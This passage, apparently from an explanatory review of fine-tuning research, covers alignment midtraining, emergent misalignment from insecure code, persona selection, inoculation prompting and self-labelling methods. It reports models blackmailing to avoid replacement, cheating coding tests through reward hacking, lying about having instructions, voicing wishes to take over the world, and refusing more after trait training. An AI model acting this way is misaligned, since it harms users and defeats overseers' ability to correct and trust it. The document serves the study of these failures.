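Similar contamination weakens the protection against agentic misalignment. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the demonstrations for Qwen2.5 with responses that violate the spec. The rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. The documents still helped at 2% contamination, but at 20% the rate returned to 67%, its level before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its starting level only at 80% contamination.

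Midtraining documents also help less with rules that the demonstrations never show. In one version, the charter had seven clauses and the demonstrations used only five. Midtraining on documents about all seven raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. Some of the documents contained worked examples of those two clauses, and the gain shrank when the researchers replaced these examples with general descriptions.

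In another setting, fine-tuning made models use less of what they had learned in midtraining. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4", midtrained models on documents about it, and fine-tuned them on programs that used four of its eight unusual features. After 1,024 examples, GLM-4.5-Air used the other four features on 50% of the test problems that called for them, down from 75%, and Gemma 12B used them on 9%, down from 48%. The demonstrations may have fitted "write ordinary Python with these four changes" as well as "write Python 4", and the models moved towards ordinary Python with the four changes.

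### Documents about good and bad AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns how an AI assistant behaves from pretraining text about AI. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. For two versions, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic articles, stories and papers in which AI systems face a tempting harmful option and either take it or reject it.

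The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful. They had generated documents for 2,671 of the scenarios. Another 1,503 scenarios, based on textbooks, had no matching documents. The models chose the harmful action this often:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
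|---|---|---|
| Whatever the web contains | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text and harmful AI systems | 51% | 40% |
| Web text and well-behaved AI systems | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI systems chose the harmful action in 9% of scenarios, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary web text. The difference remained after fine-tuning perhaps because the safety examples mostly concerned users' dangerous requests, while the scenarios concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

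The model pretrained on text about harmful systems also improved, and after fine-tuning it chose the harmful action less often than the model pretrained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target. If so, the outcome depends partly on whether the model has a clear concept of the behaviour, which fine-tuning can then encourage or discourage.

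These questions have two options, and the researchers had the resources for only one run per version. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same documents in a more demanding test. The company made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. One trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, one on 230,000 about harmful ones, and one on neither. All three then received the same demonstrations and reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

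On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller. In five of seven chat tests, the versions with good and bad documents scored about the same. The version with good documents did better in a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, and the version with bad documents did better in a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both versions scored at least as well as the one without documents. In tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks that it can pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

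### Why OpenAI found so little

OpenAI's results agree with those of Tice and colleagues where their tests overlap. The comparison with Li and colleagues is harder, because they found a large effect on agents, a setting far from both the documents and the demonstrations. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents per run and Li and colleagues used 41 million.

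A better explanation is that OpenAI's fine-tuning included no relevant demonstrations whose generalization the midtraining could influence. The company deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and mathematics problems provide no evidence about how an assistant should treat people. The closest comparison in Li and colleagues' experiments is therefore the model trained on documents without relevant demonstrations, which also did much worse than the model trained on both. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) midtrained a model to show compassion for animals and found that its advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

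*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that fine-tuning examples have to connect with the pretraining text. The researchers inserted short first-person reflections on values into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same 300,000 conversations, written in the manner of the reflections. Models that had seen the reflections throughout pretraining chose the harmful option in moral dilemmas about 18 points less often than a model that had not seen them. This advantage did not appear when the researchers instead fine-tuned on the original answers to the same prompts.

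Suitable labels can bring out values that don't appear in them. Minder and colleagues removed from fine-tuning every conversation that cited a particular article of their constitution. A model without the reflections then never cited that article, while a model with them still cited it at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles.

The form of the later training probably matters too. In the trading experiment, Baines and colleagues also trained a version of Gemma on the same ambiguous task, comparing supervised demonstrations with reinforcement learning. Charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. So adding relevant tasks to OpenAI's reinforcement learning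 might not have been enough.

The kind of document may also contribute. Li and colleagues' documents describe what this particular model values and why, while OpenAI's are stories about various AI systems. OpenAI suggests that good and bad stories often had similar effects because both made alignment more salient to the model. It also used only one set of documents and inserted them late.

The evidence is mixed on how much it matters when documents are added during pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents in the last 1% of base-model training led to harmful choices 15.2% of the time after fine-tuning, close to the 13.2% for documents spread throughout. Minder and colleagues found that reflections added only near the end of pretraining did not improve results on the moral dilemmas, though they did make the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers. The advantage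 of early reflections over late ones was 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for one with 3 billion that also had five times the data. Late training can still have a large effect, as the Qwen results show, so timing alone is unlikely to explain OpenAI's result. Missing labels seem the most likely cause, but no one has yet repeated OpenAI's runs with safety demonstrations added.

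### Different random seeds, different rules

All of these experiments change the pretraining text. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, kept the text the same and changed only the random seed, which also set the order of the data. They pretrained 278 small Transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw a city's coordinates, so they could learn the map only from the statements.

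The researchers then fine-tuned every model on a new task, which is to find the angle between the line from one city to a second and the line from a third to a fourth. In each fine-tuning example, all four cities are in the Americas or all four are elsewhere. The generalisation test mixes cities from both groups, and an answer is correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true angle.

The mixed questions are separating examples because they can reveal an error that no number of within-group examples would. Suppose a model has learned an accurate map of each group, but its map of the Americas is rotated by 40 degrees relative to the other. If all four cities are in the same group, both lines are rotated by the same amount and the angle between them is correct. If one line is in Brazil and the other is in India, the answer is wrong by 40 degrees.

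All 278 models finished pretraining with losses within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on mixed questions after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models reached 0.30, and 216 scored no higher than the level Yang and Park treat as no real generalisation. Choosing models by pretraining loss barely helps, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss reached 0.30.

Median accuracy on new questions from within the groups was 0.89, and many models that failed on mixed questions scored high on these. Like the shop's held-out test, this test contains no separating examples. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change a poor map until it fits the training questions.

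The seed used in fine-tuning mattered much less. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models fourteen times each, and only models near the borderline varied much. The BERT experiment showed that this isn't true of every task. Here, most of the variation came from pretraining, and it depended on the *combination* of starting weights and data order. Changing either one meant that the other no longer gave consistently good results.

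### Giving a model a better map

To test whether the maps caused these differences, Yang and Park gave some models a correct map. During pretraining and fine-tuning, they added a vector encoding each city's true coordinates to the network's internal activations. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The benefit therefore came from the correct geometry, not from marking each city as a separate object.

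They could also copy a map from one model to another. They took a model that generalised well as a teacher and continued to pretrain a poor model with an additional loss,

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

where h₅ is the activation after the fifth of the six layers on text x, and θ stands for the model's weights. The term is small when the two models represent the text in the same way. The researchers kept it during fine-tuning and used no mixed questions in either stage. Two poor models rose to 0.28 and 0.27.

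Training a poor model to imitate the teacher's *outputs* on the pretraining text left it at 0.07, even though the share of cases where the two models had the same most likely next token rose from 81% to between 83% and 84%. As in the linear networks of the earlier theorem, similar behaviour before fine-tuning is weak evidence that two models will learn the same thing from it.

Copying from each of 274 teachers into one poor model gave further support. The recipient tended to do better when the teacher had generalised well with its representation kept nearly fixed during fine-tuning (correlation 0.70). But copying recovered only a small part of the 0.90 possible with the true coordinates, and the researchers could not identify which property of a map makes it good. Their best predictor, a linear probe applied before fine-tuning, ranked 7 of the 15 good models in its top tenth.

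### Two groups that never met

In another version, no pretraining statement related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. Each model learned two separate maps, and its data gave little information about how they fit together. None of the 30 fine-tuning runs reached the threshold for generalisation.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned such models on all seven pretraining tasks, using statements that related the two groups, which the original pretraining had lacked. The two maps blurred together but did not merge, and all 25 runs still failed on the mixed angle questions. Copying the representation from a teacher that had learned from mixed statements worked at least partly, even though the angle examples still came only from within the groups.

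A missing concept, the first of the four failures, therefore looks harder to repair than the number of labels suggests. The new statements were enough in principle to determine how the maps joined, but the network fit the statements without combining the maps into one. More data or a different training method might succeed, but the number of labels needed to identify a rule doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning will find it.

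### Fine-tuning with the representation held nearly fixed

Yang and Park found a way to detect some poor maps without mixed questions. During fine-tuning, they penalised each model for moving away from its own earlier activations, and from time to time they updated the activations used for comparison. The angle task needs no change to the map, because no city has moved, so the penalty should make the task hard to learn only for models with poor maps.

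With the penalty, accuracy on questions from within the groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 instead of clustering near the top, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the models whose weights changed most tended to generalise worst.

A developer could use this to test whether a pretrained model suits a set of labels. If a model can learn the labels only by changing its representation a lot, it probably didn't have the intended concept. Passing the test is weaker evidence that it did. The shop's base model represents flattery well, so it could learn "please the customer" from the five replies with its representation almost unchanged. The penalty also needs careful tuning, because a very strong one stops even good models from generalising.

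A city map is much simpler than a concept such as truthfulness, so Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of public language models that includes ten pretraining runs with different seeds at each of several sizes. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then tested whether the models could combine two facts learned separately. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across seeds at 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million.

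Copying a deep layer's representation from a strong seed raised the weakest 160-million-parameter model's score from 0.222 to 0.403. Keeping that model close to its own representation raised it only to 0.256. At the larger size, copying beat this control in 22 of 24 deep-layer settings, but copying from shallower layers added little. Chance differences in pretraining can therefore affect language models too, at least small ones on an artificial task. Nobody has shown how large the effect is in models as large as those companies deploy, for which repeating pretraining even ten times would be extremely expensive.

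### The order of the pretraining data

The order in which a model learns two tasks can affect whether later labels change only one of them. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer Transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string. Each prompt had four solved examples that showed which task to do. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout training. For others, 90% of the early training examples came from one task, and the mix moved gradually to half and half.

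The researchers then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task and keep doing the other. One in ten of the fine-tuning prompts came from the task to keep, so the data contained evidence against refusing everything. Models that started with the uneven mix learned to refuse the right task with few mistakes. Models that started with the even mix also refused many prompts from the task they were meant to keep doing, especially early in fine-tuning.

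To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second layer's attention (the part that moves information between positions) with its average value. In models with the even mix, accuracy fell to 52% on copying the first symbol and 43% on copying the last, so both tasks depended on the same component. In models with the uneven start, accuracy fell to 2% on copying the first symbol but stayed at 99% on copying the last. After fine-tuning, refusal depended largely on the components that had already been important for the original tasks.

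The comparison is weaker because the researchers used only the 22 of 100 even-mix models that learned to solve new strings, while all 100 models with the uneven start learned to do so. But they found the same pattern across many settings, including a few where models with the even mix developed separate components and refused more selectively. Labels that mark one task for refusal can therefore also change a model's behavior on another task if pretraining has made both depend on the same part of the network.

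## Narrow examples that teach a broad character

Bruijns and colleagues trained small networks to refuse one task, and the networks sometimes refused two. In large language models, labels on one kind of request can change behaviour on almost every other kind. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known case by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned chat models on ordinary programming requests paired with answers containing hidden security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some of these answers expressed a wish to hurt people or take over the world.

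### Two rules for the same programs

Every label in this data fits both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "be malicious". Any question that isn't about code would separate the two rules, but the data contained none.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the effect in GPT-4.1 and describes two controls. Fine-tuning on very similar data with secure code did not cause broad misalignment, and fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested, for example to teach a security class, mostly did not either. The effect therefore depends on the assistant supplying flawed code to a user who wanted working code, not just on the code being flawed.

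Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking a model a few open questions many times and having another model score the answers. In a common version, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Emergent misalignment also appears after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Tan and colleagues even found it after training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

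If a chat model learned a simple representation of malice in pretraining, the broad rule "be malicious" may be shorter than the narrow rule "behave well, except when writing code", which needs an exception. The model could therefore learn the broad rule even though it already behaves well on everything except the new examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions directly and found the broad one easier to reach and more stable.

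### Each example as evidence about a character

A *persona* is a character, with traits and aims, that a language model learned to imitate in pretraining. Predicting the next line of a novel or a forum thread requires some model of the speaker, so a base model can continue text as many different people, fictional characters and machines would. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, propose that later training selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, we can ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

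In this account, the candidate rules are characters. A programmer who secretly adds security holes to a customer's code is probably not a competent and ethical assistant, and may be malicious. Someone who gives wrong answers to medical questions may be malicious or joking. The shop's five replies could come from an honest employee or from a salesman who likes to give good news.

Marks and colleagues also describe a strict version of this idea, in which fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule applied to characters. The earlier odds calculation then carries over. Suppose that three characters write flawed code with these invented probabilities:

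| Character | After an ordinary request | After a request for flawed code |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 1% | 90% |
| Malicious | 90% | 90% |
| Honest, except when writing code | 90% | 90% |

Suppose the honest character starts ahead of the malicious one by a million to one, because the developer has already trained the model to be a good assistant. Each flawed answer to an ordinary request multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious character by 90. After three such examples, the honest character leads by only 1.4 to 1, and after four, the malicious one leads by about 66 to 1.

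The third character fits the examples exactly as well as the malicious one, so more examples don't change the odds between them. If the exception makes the third character's description eight bits longer, the malicious character remains 256 times as likely. When users ask for flawed code, all three characters supply it equally often, so the honest one remains a million times as likely as the malicious one, consistent with the control.

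However, the strict version predicts that after thousands of examples, such a learner would be malicious on nearly every question, and real models usually aren't. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a version of Olmo 3.1 fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to the standard questions only 4.5% of the time. Marks and colleagues also consider the strict version somewhat too strong.

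### Old names for birds

In another experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. "Use old bird names" and "speak as someone in the nineteenth century" both fit the labels, and the model at least partly learned the second.

This result helps rule out a simpler explanation of emergent misalignment, that fine-tuning just wears away a model's safety training. Zhang and colleagues take that possibility seriously for harmful answers, because new training can overwrite what a network learned earlier. But losing safety training would not make a model give the wrong number of states. Training on the bird names must have drawn on something else the model had learned about people who use them.

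Statements about a character can have the same effect as examples of its behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The documents in *Model Spec Midtraining* probably work similarly.

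The account also applies to ordinary product decisions. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep its instructions confidential. It could train the assistant to say that it has no instructions or that it can't share them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to make the assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

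If an answer's meaning depends on the request, developers can change what a model learns by rewriting the requests and keeping the answers the same. *Inoculation prompting* does this by asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and omitting that request after training.

In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. The researchers repeated the training with a sentence before each example telling the model that it always speaks Spanish. When prompted without that sentence, the new model answered in English, still often in capitals. In a second test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the fine-tuned model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish training examples included the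 sentence, the model reliably answered in French.

The method also works against emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers in models trained on insecure code, unpopular tastes or *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention them failed.

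According to Marks and colleagues, the extra sentence changes what the answer implies about the Assistant, because writing insecure code on request is just following instructions. Tan and colleagues suggest a more general mechanism, in which the prompt makes the behaviour likely before training starts, so training has less error to correct and puts less pressure on the model to change across all contexts. This also covers writing in Spanish or in capital letters, which is weak evidence of anyone's character.

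A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found support for the general mechanism. In four of five cases, prompts that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to suppress it better when used in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the base model cheat on coding tasks, yet they still reduced cheating after fine-tuning, so the mechanism can't be the whole explanation.

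One of their experiments has the same form as the shop's problem. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambience had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 2 or less. The test data reversed this pattern. Asking the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. The researchers didn't need labels on examples where the two rules disagree, but they had to know the rival rule.

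The wording of an inoculation prompt can matter a great deal. In a test of whether a model agrees with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Inoculation also doesn't remove the unwanted behaviour completely. In Tan and colleagues' models, instructions about code security could still bring out misaligned answers to unrelated questions. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports Dubiński and colleagues' finding that inoculation can hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it in place for prompts that resemble the training data.

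The shop's owners could add "never mention doubt" to the training prompts. The five replies would then be weaker evidence for "sound confident", but no better evidence for truthfulness. How the model acts without the added sentence would depend largely on its behavior before training.

### Wrong answers and lies

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to do harm because the advice is itself harmful. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on answers that were false but not harmful in themselves. The answers covered mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, and were sorted into five levels of wrongness. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to more than 60% at the worst. The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers, but still assigned more probability to the right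 ones in multiple-choice questions.

Very wrong answers differ from slightly wrong ones in many ways, so the researchers also taught the model the same false facts using two sets of answers. The first set came from a model told to assert the fact and never admit that it was false. The second came from a model given a description of a world where the fact was true. The researchers removed these prompts before fine-tuning. For 11 of 12 facts, the second set caused less misalignment. Across the facts in the first set, misalignment rose with how strongly a probe of the network's activations still favoured the truth (correlation 0.96).

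The persona selection model predicts this. Stating something you know to be false makes you a liar, but being mistaken doesn't, and neither does living in a world where the statement is true. However, the two sets of answers also differed in wording, which may explain some of the gap. If the result holds more generally, the shop's mistaken replies about opened headphones could teach the model more than one wrong rule. They could also make it less honest about other products if it already has good evidence that the replies are false.

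### Directions inside the network

If labels select a character from pretraining, fine-tuning should mostly strengthen what the network already represents. Marks and colleagues describe how Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this in GPT-4o. Wang's team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature became more active in misaligned models, and misalignment increased when the team strengthened that feature and decreased when they weakened it. In pretraining documents, the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

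In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, and adjusting one in a misaligned model brought the rate almost back to normal.

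In 2025, Soligo and colleagues used differences between average activations to find a direction in a model's activation space that increases or reduces misalignment. These directions were nearly the same for models fine-tuned on different bad advice, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This would fit the idea that all the datasets select the same "be malicious" rule.

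Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of data:

| Base model | Datasets compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | Bad medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | Bad medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | Bad medical advice, unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

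The directions agree when the datasets have a similar conversational form, but much less when one consists of code, even if the content is the same. Removing the medical model's own direction from Olmo's activations reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised them to 15.3%. Similar datasets therefore seem to share a direction, but it doesn't represent malice in general.

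### Misalignment near the training data

Li and colleagues also tested how far the effect spreads, using 822 prompts from real conversations that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured how far the base model's activations were from its average activations on the fine-tuning prompts, then scored the fine-tuned model's answer for harmfulness. Prompts closer to the fine-tuning prompts tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation for single prompts is weaker. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average.

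Models seem to learn something close to a rule between the narrow and broad ones: "be malicious when a request resembles these examples". A fairly loose resemblance seems to be enough.

Li and colleagues see this as evidence against the persona account. When they simply told four models to be evil, harmfulness was not consistently related to distance, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69. Their result counts against the idea that the model adopts a character equally everywhere. It is less of a problem for the idea that examples are evidence about character, because people also behave differently in different settings, and Marks and colleagues don't specify how widely such evidence should apply.

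The large effect of tiny changes to a prompt is harder to explain. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the average harmfulness of the answers varied by more than 50 points out of 100. A model with a stable character would not vary this much. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that harmful fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. When playing assigned roles, their misaligned models gave more extreme and less consistent answers to questionnaires.

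### What the model and the training contribute

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a paper by Zhang and colleagues for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines training, the pretrained model and the data separately. In most cases, the better a model had learned the narrow data, the more misaligned it became elsewhere. The researchers hoped that a different training schedule might lead to the narrow rule, but of the 29 they compared for one model and one dataset, none gave clearly better behaviour elsewhere at an equal or lower training loss. On sets of more than 200 questions, the largest such advantage was 2 to 5 points out of 100. Training on the same labels at a different pace is therefore unlikely to make a model learn the narrow rule instead of the broad character.

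The pretrained model affects which questions get bad answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of each misaligned model and its base model on the same questions and found an average correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3. The overall score distributions usually differed, so fine-tuning had not simply returned the models to their state before safety training. Activations from before fine-tuning predicted about 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions afterwards. These tests mostly used one family of models and a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

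*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in an artificial world, where small models learned tasks in two versions, one of which stood for misaligned behaviour. The misaligned version's share of pretraining ranged from 32.5% to 100%. This share hardly affected how widely misalignment spread after narrow fine-tuning on an easy task, but for the hardest task, misalignment elsewhere rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 of its level on the trained task. A broad rule may need enough support in pretraining before narrow labels can select it.

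### Is the effect a mirage?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust these findings are. Earlier work had suggested that a little good data quickly reverses emergent misalignment. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again.

Misalignment rose sharply in the first stage, fell within 40 examples in the second, and stayed low in the third, even though the model was again learning from bad advice. Most of this apparently rapid and lasting recovery depended on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, renewed training on bad advice misaligned the model again.

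They also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They found one, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour, and later stages showed many similar fluctuations.

The study used one model and mainly one dataset. It weakens claims about the cure much more than claims about the effect. Misalignment appeared in the first stage, before any safe answers could interfere, and Li and colleagues found it in five other models. Rao and colleagues don't deny that it exists. But their results on length and Li and colleagues' results on format both indicate that the amount of misalignment after fine-tuning depends heavily on features of the data unrelated to good or bad behaviour. A single percentage for "emergent misalignment from bad advice" therefore means little without the exact data and test questions.

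### Good behaviour can spread too

If narrow bad examples can select a bad character, narrow good examples might select a good one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, using conversations about 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and rewarded answers that showed the traits. They trained a comparison model for the same amount on only the usual data.

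The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and helpfulness, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three.

A narrower experiment more closely resembles the work on emergent misalignment. The extra 5% consisted only of conversations about health, and the tests were about other subjects. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests. On coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. However, its gain from 0.84 to 0.88 on a set of Betley and colleagues' misalignment questions could have been due to chance.

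The researchers also kept the conversations from the full set and changed only the reward, to favour general helpfulness and following instructions. None of the ten tests they repeated improved significantly, so the subjects of the conversations can't explain the gains. A reward for general helpfulness probably fits too many characters, including one that aims to please the customer, while a reward for admitting uncertainty when a user demands a definite answer excludes some of them.

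OpenAI's experiment only partly mirrors the one by Betley and colleagues, whose examples all came from situations where the narrow and broad rules agree. OpenAI deliberately generated hard cases, with conflicting interests or uncertain facts, in which being agreeable and being honest lead to different answers. The health data covered a narrow subject but contained many separating examples for the traits that mattered.

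Some of the improvement came with more caution. The model trained on the full set of traits refused 23.9% of requests in the safety tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only requests that neither model refused. On tests built from real users' conversations, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

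Finally, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its score on the misalignment questions fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model from before reinforcement learning. On one of two health tests, its medical answers worsened almost as much as the other model's, so it had learned much of the narrow behaviour but little of the broad one. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on the comparison model that had the usual training, so the cause may be reinforcement learning in general.

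## When the most prominent feature is not the intended one

Training on insecure code can make a model malicious because the model already represents malicious characters. A learner depends heavily on what the pretrained model represents when it has few labels, and almost entirely when it has none.

Suppose the shop has a thousand old replies, some true and some false, and nobody has time to check them. A program could split them into two groups along the clearest division in the base model's representations. If that division is between true and false replies, a single label is enough to name both groups. The program would sort by tone instead if the clearest division were between cheerful and gloomy replies, and a million more replies would make that division clearer without making it about truth. This method applies the cluster assumption to a model's representations instead of to raw inputs,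 and the assumption holds only if the feature people want is also the most prominent one.

### Labels that a model gives itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced *Internal Coherence Maximization*. A pretrained model labels a set of claims True or False, and the researchers then fine-tune it on those labels. The method looks for the set of labels D with the highest score:

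U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D), or *mutual predictability*, is the sum, over all claims, of the log probability that the model assigns to a claim's label given all the other claims and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that are both marked True, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

If the labels of four claims follow a pattern that the model recognises, each label might have a probability of 0.9 given the other three, and P(D) is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern, each has a probability of about 0.5 and P(D) is −2.77. With α = 50, the value Wen and colleagues try first, the patterned labels score about 118 points higher. A contradiction between two labels lowers the score by only 2 points, so the method needs a separate step to repair contradictions.

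Nobody can score every possible set, since a thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings. The program searches instead:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and adds the label that the model finds most likely given the current ones. It can also pick a claim that already has a label, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the best.
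4. It accepts the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it accepts with probability exp(−Δ/T).
5. It lowers the "temperature" T and returns to step 2.

T starts at 10, so a change that lowers the score by 5 points initially has a 61% chance of being accepted. After a thousand steps, the chance is about 2%. Accepting such changes early helps the search leave a bad starting point, and accuracy fell only moderately when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong.

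The score rewards any pattern the model recognises, so something has to connect the pattern to the task. One of the paper's examples has the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", together with the reverse of each. Marking the two quoted claims True is a coherent pattern, and so is marking them False. The model finds the first more likely because of the word "harmless". The wording of the claim therefore names the groups, as a label did in Castelli and Cover's setting. People still have to write that wording, as Wen, Ankner and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work.

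### Results against human labels

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 base models on labels from different sources and compared the models' accuracy on new claims. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies.

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | The model's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
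| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Which reply is better? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

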